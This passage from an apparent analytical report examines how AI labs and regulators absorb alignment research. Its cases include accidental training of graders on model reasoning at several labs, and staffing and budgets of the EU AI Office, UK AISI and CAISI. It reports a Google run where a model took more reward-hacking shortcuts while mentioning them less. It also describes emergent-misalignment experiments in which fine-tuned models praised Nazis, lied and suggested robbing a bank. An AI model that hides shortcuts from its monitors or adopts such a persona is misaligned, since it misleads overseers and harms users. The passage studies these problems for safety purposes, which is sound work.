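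OpenAI then checked whether the accident had done damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, some of whose staff had co-written the 2025 paper, mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. Most of the remaining concern was that the model might have stopped making some rare but revealing remark, which would not show up in an average score.

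*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) credits OpenAI's account to Carroll, Korbak, Dou, Baker and Kivlichan. Korbak was joint first author of the 2025 paper and Baker was one of its senior authors, while the other three had worked on the datasets that the company released in April. OpenAI clearly had people who understood the finding, but it lacked a reliable way to apply it in every training run.

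Anthropic's record is longer. The earliest case in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is Claude Opus 4, which came out before the 2025 paper, when the company seems to have had no clear position on whether to avoid training on reasoning. By Opus 4.6, the problem was technical. One error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, near the end of training. A separate error went unnoticed through Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes.

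Redwood Research could only speculate about how this happened. Its guess was that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimated that a few hours of one person's work should have revealed the larger error, and that a process to catch most such errors in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suggested reading a random sample of exactly what the graders received. A simple calculation shows how well this would work if the reader recognises every exposed sample:

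| Share of training samples affected | Chance that 100 random samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

A modest check would almost certainly have caught the largest accident, but catching the smallest one would have required automation. Whoever does the checking would also have to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault, which depends on somebody passing on the alignment researchers' advice. Low priority may also have contributed, since Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case relied little on written reasoning at the time.

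Google reported an accident of its own in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) also reached the model's reasoning. It presents the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures for the run are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

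During training, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

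Google's result is much more worrying than OpenAI's, but the two don't contradict each other. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the reasoning revealed, whereas OpenAI found no clear sign that its graders' scores depended on the reasoning. The harm an accident does probably depends on what the grader rewards or penalises, as well as on how often its input includes the reasoning.

### Why understanding was not enough

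In its own diagnosis, posted on X, OpenAI (2026) wrote that training a model depends on many people as well as many technical steps, so a company has to design the training process itself to keep graders from scoring the reasoning. A researcher can understand this advice in an afternoon, but to apply it, the company has to control what every grader receives, in environments that different teams write and revise, and keep doing so for each new model. Other safety measures are difficult to apply for the same reason. Shah and Farquhar describe adding probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, as a complex change because it touched many parts of Google's production systems.

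The management literature has tended to neglect this kind of work. Lane and colleagues complained that it focuses on research and development, and so favours technological knowledge over knowledge of processes, such as managerial techniques and manufacturing know-how. Easterby-Smith and colleagues (2008) agreed. The accidents suggest that the same distinction matters in AI labs. Someone who knows why a grader should not see the reasoning may not know which of several hundred environments passes it to the grader, and the engineer who wrote that environment may never have read the 2025 paper.

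This complicates premise 2 without refuting it. The companies did need expertise to apply the finding, but part of that expertise was knowledge of their own training systems, combined with enough alignment knowledge to see the problem. A count of alignment researchers would not measure that combination. An organisation with few experts could also have a second problem, because hiring people who understand alignment papers won't by itself give it control over its own procedures.

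η also describes the failure poorly. If realised capacity meant the share of training that followed the advice, OpenAI would score at least 98.5% on GPT-5.4 Thinking and Anthropic about 92% on Mythos Preview. A manufacturer that adopts a cheaper method in 92% of its plants gets roughly 92% of the savings, but a company that hides the reasoning from its graders in 92% of training may still lose much of the benefit, since the remaining 8% could be enough to change how the model writes.

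### Catching the error as a use of the finding

One can also read these events as a success. A company that had not absorbed the advice would have had no reason to search its old training runs for violations. OpenAI built a detector, ran experiments to measure the damage, showed a draft to outside critics and added information they said was missing. It also announced work on real-time detection, further safeguards and better internal checks. Google analysed its faulty run and published an unflattering result. Both companies changed what they did because of a finding, which counts as direct use and, on Zahra and George's definition, as realised capacity.

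There are good reasons to accept this reading. It also shows a bias in the evidence, because the public record covers only companies that looked for the problem and disclosed it. A developer that has never reported such an accident may have excellent controls, or it may never have checked. Ranking companies by how few accidents they admit would reward those that never checked.

But the companies found these problems late. OpenAI found its problem after it had trained and released the affected models. Anthropic found one error in the training of Opus 4.6 while another was still spreading to later models, and Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first discovery. The companies probably had only part of the capacity they needed when they trained the models, though OpenAI, at least, seems to have gained more by investigating. Whether that improvement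 lasts depends on whether the new checks stop the same kind of error from returning.

Keeping every grader away from a model's reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Redwood Research warned that companies could focus too narrowly on this rule, because reasoning can become less informative in other ways, for instance when developers train a model on the outputs of an earlier model that already had the problem.

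### Signs that an organisation has used a finding

Replicating a finding is good evidence that an organization has assimilated it. Staff who circulate or cite a paper have only acquired it, whereas staff who repeat the experiment on their own system may get a different result and have to explain why. Google DeepMind's alignment team did something similar when it ran its own experiments to test the argument that models need written reasoning for hard tasks. A regulator that trains no models could show comparable understanding by asking a developer for the control experiment that would settle a disputed result.

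Transformation is harder to observe. It usually requires an internal owner, a person or team responsible for the finding across every group it affects. Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic had nobody in this role. It had also heard that some people at OpenAI were working hard to keep reasoning out of training. Reasoning still got into training there by accident, so an owner also needs the authority and tools to inspect other teams' work.

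The clearest sign of exploitation is a change in what happens by default, when nobody is thinking about the issue. A memo asking staff to be careful doesn't change the default, but a lab could write its training software so that graders never receive the reasoning unless an engineer deliberately overrides the setting. A regulator could add a question to the standard request it sends every developer.

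Defaults can fail, so the organisation also needs a check that the change holds. Redwood Research proposed one that a lab could automate. It alters the reasoning in a sample of attempts, leaves everything else the same, and measures whether the score changes. The lab could test the check by planting a faulty environment and timing how long it takes somebody to notice.

Outsiders will find this last sign the hardest to see. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, partly because the models seemed to describe their own misbehaviour so readily. The monitorability results that Korbak and colleagues wanted in system cards would not have corrected that impression, since OpenAI's score barely changed during the affected training. The company found the error by searching its own training records, which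 no outsider could have done without access to them.

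## How much technical expertise governments have

Regulators and government institutes often depend on information from the firms they oversee or test, because those firms hold the training records and unreleased models and employ many of the people who understand them. The firms may not want to share too much. Public bodies also get little feedback on how well they are learning, because they don't lose sales when they misread a finding.

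Premise 3 was that many governments have too few people with the relevant knowledge. How many they need depends partly on which companies those people have to learn from.

### Learning from the companies under supervision

Lane and Lubatkin proposed relative absorptive capacity in 1998 because a firm may learn easily from one partner and hardly at all from another. They expected a firm to learn best from a partner with similar basic knowledge, a similar structure and pay policy, and similar views about which problems matter commercially.

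In one study of alliances, pharmaceutical companies learned more from biotechnology companies when the partners shared basic scientific knowledge and when their employees published in the same outlets. Similar pay practices and similar ways of running research also helped.

Having similar technology may matter less to learning between organizations than this suggests. *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning* (Schildt, Keil and Maula, 2012) used citations between partners' patents to track learning in alliances. Learning rose and later fell over the course of an alliance, and similar technology increased it only modestly.

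A regulator and a frontier lab differ on nearly everything that helped alliance partners learn from each other in the 1998 study. They pay differently, their staff seldom publish in the same places, and the regulator has to follow far more formal procedures. Alliance partners have also agreed to work together, whereas a company under investigation may prefer to explain as little as the law allows. A regulator would therefore probably learn less from a lab than an alliance partner equally similar to the lab would.

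Relative absorptive capacity can also explain why a regulator might supervise one risk well and another badly. If most of its technical staff come from computer security, they could talk to a lab's security team almost as colleagues and would notice a weak answer about protecting a model from theft. But they might not notice when the alignment team gives a weak answer about a missing control experiment.

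Governments can narrow the gap by hiring people from the labs. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google. These recruits know how a lab works and whom to ask, but they may share their former employer's assumptions about which risks are serious, so an office would not want to hire only from labs.

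### How two American regulators kept up

George Washington University's *Regulatory Capacity* (September 2026) offers a more hopeful picture of public bodies. It compares two very different cases to examine whether regulators use the same strategies as firms to keep up with fast-moving technology.

The first case was gene therapy, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates centrally. A company must pass the agency's review before it can test a new treatment on people. The FDA had decades of experience with conventional drugs, but gene therapies raised less familiar problems, such as benefits that fade over time and side effects that appear years later. The other case was connected and automated vehicles, which no single agency oversees. One federal agency sets vehicle safety standards, another oversees commercial trucks and buses, and the states license drivers. Self-driving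 cars fit poorly into rules that treat the driver and the vehicle separately.

In both cases, the regulators used several strategies to bring expertise into their decisions, some of which resembled what firms do. Unlike firms, though, the agencies treated absorptive capacity as a public good and spent their own resources helping people outside the agency understand, translate and use new knowledge. The study calls these activities "convening" and "seeding", which seem to mean bringing people together to work through a new technology and helping expertise develop elsewhere. In AI, a government workshop where labs and academics compare tests for deceptive behaviour would be convening, and UK AISI's funding of outside research looks like seeding.

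Unlike a firm, which has little reason to educate its competitors, a regulator benefits when companies and universities are better informed, because they send it better evidence and give it more people to consult. But it still needs someone who can tell which experts to invite and which projects to fund.

The study's evidence probably comes from the interviews for *The capacity challenge* (Posch and colleagues, 2023), which covers the same two cases and the same question. Posch and colleagues conducted 33 interviews, 19 on gene editing and 14 on vehicles, with regulators, company staff, scientists, consultants and lawyers. They concluded that agencies with the budget invest in expertise much as firms do. Agencies that lack the budget or can't recruit find other ways to strengthen their technical ability, and some prefer these because building up their own staff would take too long. In many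 cases, the regulators did not lag behind the companies in understanding the technology.

This finding counts against the view that regulators inevitably fall behind, but it depends on a small sample. Posch and colleagues found many interviewees through referrals and spoke to everyone who agreed, so people with a good opinion of the process may have been more willing to take part. The transcripts they released date from July 2018 to April 2020, and conditions may have changed since. *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States* (Modina, Ruggles and Makower, 2024) surveyed investors and innovators in the same industry, who complained of staff turnover at the FDA, opaque approvals and administrative inefficiency. Respondents with products to sell have an interest in faster approval, but turnover is a specific complaint and could erode the expertise the earlier interviewees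 described.

The two regulators also control access to a market, an advantage that AI bodies have only in part. Companies benefit when the regulators approve their products, and Posch and colleagues think this leads companies to support the agencies' budgets and legitimacy. AI developers do not need the AI Office's approval before they release a model, and UK AISI and CAISI do not offer approval.

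Even so, AI companies gain something from government testing. Reich, who worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that it let companies credibly claim that their models had been tested independently. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may support testing only as long as it does not seriously inconvenience them.

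### How civil servants use research

Officials in ordinary ministries may be much less prepared than the FDA's reviewers. Bédard and Ouimet (2012), in *Cognizance and Consultation of Randomized Controlled Trials among Ministerial Policy Analysts*, surveyed analysts in 17 Quebec ministries about randomised controlled trials, which assign people to a treatment by chance to measure its effect. A fairly large share of the analysts said they had never heard of these trials, which are much older and more widely taught than any method in alignment research.

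In 2010, Ouimet, Bédard and colleagues looked for factors associated with whether staff in Quebec ministries consulted research. Direct contact with academics was among the strongest, but access to research databases, type of training, continuing professional development and a belief that research was relevant were almost as strongly associated. No factor predicted much alone. In statistical simulations, a large difference appeared only when several factors changed together.

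*The Mobilization of Scientific Evidence by Public Policy Analysts* (Bédard, 2015) tested a model of absorptive capacity on data from Quebec analysts. It separated each factor's direct effect from its indirect effect through other factors. Physical access to research and the analyst's field of training had considerable effects.

These results support premise 2, since training in the right field seems to matter even in an organisation that sells nothing. They also suggest that a ministry would gain more from hiring a specialist if it also gave that person journal access and time with researchers. However, the surveys covered only one point in time, so they cannot establish causation. For example, analysts who already like research may seek out academics. Analysts may also consult a paper without using it in a decision. Ouimet and colleagues also found large differences between policy sectors,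 so the exact pattern may not hold for AI.

### The EU AI Office

A Commission official gave the most detailed breakdown of the AI Office's staff in July 2026, just before its enforcement powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

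Other counts of the safety team differ slightly, but not by enough to affect any conclusion about capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament in June that it was over 40. A New York Times article from late September, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put it at about 40 and described the know-how needed for enforcement as still being built.

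Accounts of the office's growth also conflict. The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, and Soares made clear that these depended on the EU's 2027 budget. But in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, McNeil (2026) wrote that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. Because the existing safety team also happens to have 38 people, a reader could easily conclude that the office had already doubled its safety staff.

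Its earlier hiring plans suggest that approved posts can also take a long time to fill. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following July, it had 145. Some recruits may have replaced people who left, but the office was still about 15 short of its target more than six months after the deadline.

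The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people in July. If the office filled all 38 proposed posts and assigned every new hire to those two teams, they would have 110. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has well over 100 responsibilities under the AI Act, so it can't devote all its staff to the most dangerous models. A proposed amendment, the Digital Omnibus, would give it more, including supervising some AI systems built into very large online platforms.

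The number of people who can judge alignment research is harder to establish. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 20 or so technical people, but a cybersecurity expert may not be able to judge a machine-learning experiment. The unit does have experienced AI researchers, such as Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in 2024, some of whom may work in other teams. Based on the published figures, anywhere from a handful of people to several dozen could properly assess the invented paper on suppressing a model's test signal.

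### The British and American institutes

UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office's whole safety team was less than half the size of that technical staff nearly a year later. UK AISI has no law to enforce, so its technical staff can spend more time on research and testing. The other 160 or so staff should not be counted as alignment experts, but some of them presumably help get findings to ministers or companies.

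CAISSI's budget is better documented than its headcount. Reich recalled that the American institute, CAISSI's predecessor, began with a very small staff and no authorisation or funding of its own from Congress, relying on "basically couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford University lent Reich to the government and paid his salary. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the centre received $10 million for the fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two. Both accounts can be true if the money in earlier years came from a wider budget. ABC News also reported the $10 million figure in November and said it was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI.

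The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, estimated the centre's working budget at about $15 million a year by adding half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the annual appropriation. It estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work, such as basic evaluations and baseline standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

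IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 per employee and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal running costs, for a total of about $350,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. IFP also added 10% of personnel costs for other overheads, then 10% of that new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This brings the budget per employee to about $454,000 ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18).

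| Annual budget | People if all the money goes on staff | People after overheads, contracts and computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current appropriation) | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million (including the loan) | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million (the House bill that FedScoop described) | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million (IFP's minimal version) | 74 | 57 |
| $84 million (IFP's full version) | 240 | about 185 |

Some of these people would be managers and support staff. At IFP's ratio of six to ten technical employees per support employee, about 19 or 20 of the 22 people in the top row would be technical. They would have less than $700,000 a year for computing. This is a rough limit on paid staff, and it would be lower if CAISSI hired senior researchers, who would cost more than IFP's average. CAISSI could have more people if universities lend them, as Stanford lent Reich.

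IFP's estimate of $84 million is close to the British budget, but this isn't strong evidence that either figure is right, because IFP used UK AISI as one of its benchmarks. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending as a share of the total government budget. That comparison is much less useful, because the cost of testing a model doesn't rise in proportion to a government's budget.

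Extra money might not go to alignment. Much of IFP's list concerns cyberattacks, weapons and foreign models. The item closest to alignment is a $3.5 million programme to bring AI expertise into government, enough to pay for ten people at $350,000 each. The programme includes working with outside researchers on interpretability and controlling AI systems.

American politicians broadly agree that CAISI needs more money. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's minimal version. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the $20 million House bill, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

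### Why governments struggle to hire

A larger budget helps only if the right people will take the jobs. Transformer found that the EU AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. That is good pay by academic standards, and its staff pay little tax, but technical employees at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

The pay gap between government and industry is also wide in the United States. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, March 2026) reports that the main federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, and that bonuses could normally raise total pay to no more than $250,600. It puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Even with the largest bonuses normally allowed, an official at the top of the federal scale would therefore earn about half as much as the median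 engineer in industry. Someone who leaves a lab for government may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies.

Some technologists are interested in government work despite the lower pay. The US Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The programme covers technical work of every kind, so many of those people probably could not assess an alignment experiment. But the response suggests that a shorter commitment or a more attractive job can partly make up for lower pay.

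Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty". This would bring in recent knowledge of how labs work, which is valuable in a fast-moving field, but people would leave soon after learning how the centre operates and whom to persuade. Much of that knowledge is unwritten, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, so a successor has to learn it again.

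Governments also lose candidates by hiring slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some people took other jobs during the several months the AI Office needed to process their applications. US agencies' standard hiring rules, which require rigid rankings of applicants, cause similar problems. Agencies can bypass most of these rules for technical AI jobs until 2028, so Salvador and colleagues regard attracting suitable candidates as the greater challenge.

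The AI Office also recruits from a smaller pool, since its staff must be EU citizens. It faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few Europeans had the necessary expertise and that those who did often moved to the United States or preferred cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

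Vacancies and turnover in senior posts make it harder for governments to use the technical expertise they have. In autumn 2025, the AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. At CAISI, one director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the head of CAISI's parent institute was also serving as CAISI's acting director. An organisation can keep its technical staff through such a period, but it may have nobody with the time or authority to act on their advice.

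Several things helped the UK to hire faster. UK AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. It could pay more than the usual civil service salary and accept people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its founders kept it free of much of the government's bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a start-up. At least two AI Office employees moved to UK AISI in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from UK AISI to the AI Office.

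With only one British institute to compare, we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered. UK AISI presumably couldn't match the labs' highest salaries either, so its growth suggests that governments can recruit dozens of technical people without matching them. Early recruits may also have made later hiring easier, because researchers like to work where they have peers. The AI Office can't copy the whole approach, because it needs lawyers and formal procedures for decisions that companies can challenge in court.

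### What 38 people can check

By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some developers, including Meta, had not, so the EU AI Office has to deal with roughly 30 providers. Its safety team has 38 people, little more than one per provider. Whether this is enough depends on how many of the 38 can assess alignment evidence and how evenly they divide their attention among providers.

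Suppose each qualified person works 200 days a year and spends half that time supervising particular models. Each provider releases two models a year, and one person needs 10 days to read a model's safety report and follow up on the answers. An experiment to settle a disputed result takes four people eight weeks, or 160 working days in total. These numbers are invented, but they show which factors matter most.

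| Qualified staff | Providers covered | Days spent on reports | Days left over | Experiments the team could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 600 | 1,800 | 11, for 60 models |
| 24 | 5 | 100 | 2,300 | 14, for 10 models |
| 6 | 30 | 600 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 3, for 10 models |

With 24 qualified people, the team could read every report and still run some experiments of its own. With six, it could read the reports but would have no time left to test the claims in them. A total headcount of 38 could mean either. Focusing on five providers would help a great deal in both cases, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI recommended something similar to Soares. She counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and thought they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. But the office would then know less about the other 25 providers, one of which might have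 an unusual safety problem or a model that is more capable than anyone realised.

The office can also shift much of the work to the companies. Christoph notes that companies outside the code of practice can expect more requests for information, while signatories receive more trust. Trusting signatories saves time, although a signature is weak evidence that a company's tests are sound. The office could also ask a company to run the disputed experiment itself. If judging the result took 10 days, the six specialists in the last row could review up to 50 experiments instead of running three. Outside evaluators, including the EU's scientific panel, could take on some of the rest. The specialists would still need to choose the right experiment and recognise a bad one.

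Some problems are too hard for a team of this size to find by itself. Grading errors went unnoticed in Anthropic's own training environments, and 38 officials could not search the equivalent records of one large company, let alone 30. They could instead ask every provider how it detects such errors and how quickly it caught the last one. One well-informed official could write these questions in an afternoon, but sorting good answers from evasive ones would take much longer.

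Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. This is good evidence that it can act quickly with its present staff. Only its later decisions, such as a follow-up question about a missing control experiment or an order to repeat a test, could provide evidence that it can learn from the replies.

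Christensen (2025) argues in *Evidence and Policy-Making* that the use of evidence in government depends on whether experts work in separate units, how close they are to decision-makers and how the organisation recruits. He cites a study by Smith in which divisions between departments and layers of hierarchy stopped research on health inequality from circulating while officials were making policy. Christensen's own argument is theoretical, and he does not think that one arrangement is always best. For instance, a separate unit can help specialists keep up their skills but can also leave them out of important decisions.

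The AI Office has put its safety and compliance staff in separate teams, so a specialist's doubts about a test might not make it into a legal request. The two teams are small enough for their members to know one another, which should help. If the office gets the 38 new posts, it could fill a few with people who can read both a machine-learning paper and the AI Act.

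## How research capacity differs between AI labs

Safety research seems to be very unevenly spread across AI labs. In a recent comparison of nine developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced about 90% of the safety publications. Outsiders know little about how well most of the other six understand alignment research.

### Nine companies compared

This comparison comes from the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June and asked seven outside reviewers to grade each company. Many indicators, such as watermarking and military use, have little to do with absorbing research, and companies score higher on one for answering the institute's own survey. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to absorptive capacity, but two indicators are better guides.

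One of them counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It includes research on interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not model cards or papers on hallucination. Zach Stein-Perlman started the list for his project AI Lab Watch, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
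|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

If Cohen and Levinthal were right that a firm's own research helps it learn from others, the companies with no listed publications may be less able to use outside findings. But a company can read and apply research without publishing any. The list may also be incomplete, because the institute's staff added the last five companies in the table to Stein-Perlman's list and may have missed some of their work, especially in Chinese. Z.ai has no publications on the list, yet the institute credited it with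 "some proactive safety research built into products".

The other indicator covers support for outside researchers. Anthropic pays for four-month fellowships supervised by its own staff. OpenAI has promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created, and Google DeepMind has a fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year. All three also provide mentors for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no formal mentorship or grant programme for safety research at the other six labs.

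These programmes probably help the labs learn, too. A mentor sees results before publication, and the lab can later hire people whose work it already knows. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral help outsiders by releasing the weights of their models (the numbers that training produces), so that anyone can study them closely. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A company benefits from the resulting research only if somebody there reads it.

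The companies that publish little differ from one another. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for the whole company, and the reviewers thought it more open than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies. Z.ai says it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published it. The institute found no such strategy at DeepSeek and criticised all three Chinese companies for leaving too much to government guidance. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, which suggests that hiring a few alignment researchers would change little there.

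The institute was blunter about xAI, where it saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, so the reviewers had to rely on public documents and the company's earlier answers. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers and engages with the wider safety community. This and the institute's finding could both be true if xAI has hired very few safety researchers so far.

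### Who counts as safety staff

The five companies that answered the survey were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The institute asked them to describe their technical safety teams and say roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in each. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and filtering harmful content. OpenAI listed eight groups and projects, including mechanistic interpretability and alignment evaluations.

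In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated how many people work on AI safety at four labs. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, puts the total at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

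This estimate gives OpenAI more than half of the safety staff at the four companies, but OpenAI produced only about a quarter of their safety publications. Its staff may publish less, or the two counts may cover different work. For example, most definitions of safety staff include people who build filters against abusive requests, but they may never need to read an alignment paper.

Counts of the wider field also depend on judgements about whom to include. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, one reader asked why the analysis included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies with safety teams. The author replied that estimating staff at the non-technical organisations had required guessing what fraction of them worked on AI safety. Different but equally reasonable guesses could change a total considerably.

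The 3.4% figure is also an imperfect measure of research capacity, because a company that doubled its sales force would lower its percentage without losing any researchers. The estimate for xAI is still informative. Even if the true number were three times as high, xAI would have fewer than ten people to follow the field, test its models and persuade colleagues to change the training.

In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological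 and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither the Financial Times nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead this work, divided by subject.

Nobody seems to have lost a job in the July change, so a headcount would not show it, but it could still affect the company's ability to use research. Specialists may have more influence inside the teams that train models, but a finding that concerns several subjects may not reach anyone with time to deal with it. Constantin worried that no single team now had a complete overview. The effect on alignment research may be small, though, because the subjects involved are mostly dangerous capabilities.

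### How a finding about insecure code reached the labs

Comparing how several companies responded to the same finding is a better test of research capacity than counting their papers or people. Emergent misalignment is a good candidate because the finding came from outside the big labs and concerned the way they all train models.

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. In these 6,000 examples, the assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code that nobody had asked for, and gave no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They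 did not see it in models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Four months later, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which reproduced the effect and tested whether it was limited to code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but not after training on correct answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

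The same problem appeared with reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. This is more surprising than the fine-tuning result because a reward is only a number, so the model had no text from a badly behaved assistant to copy. It must therefore have been easy for training to bring out the bad behaviour. In some of their written reasoning, the models mentioned taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

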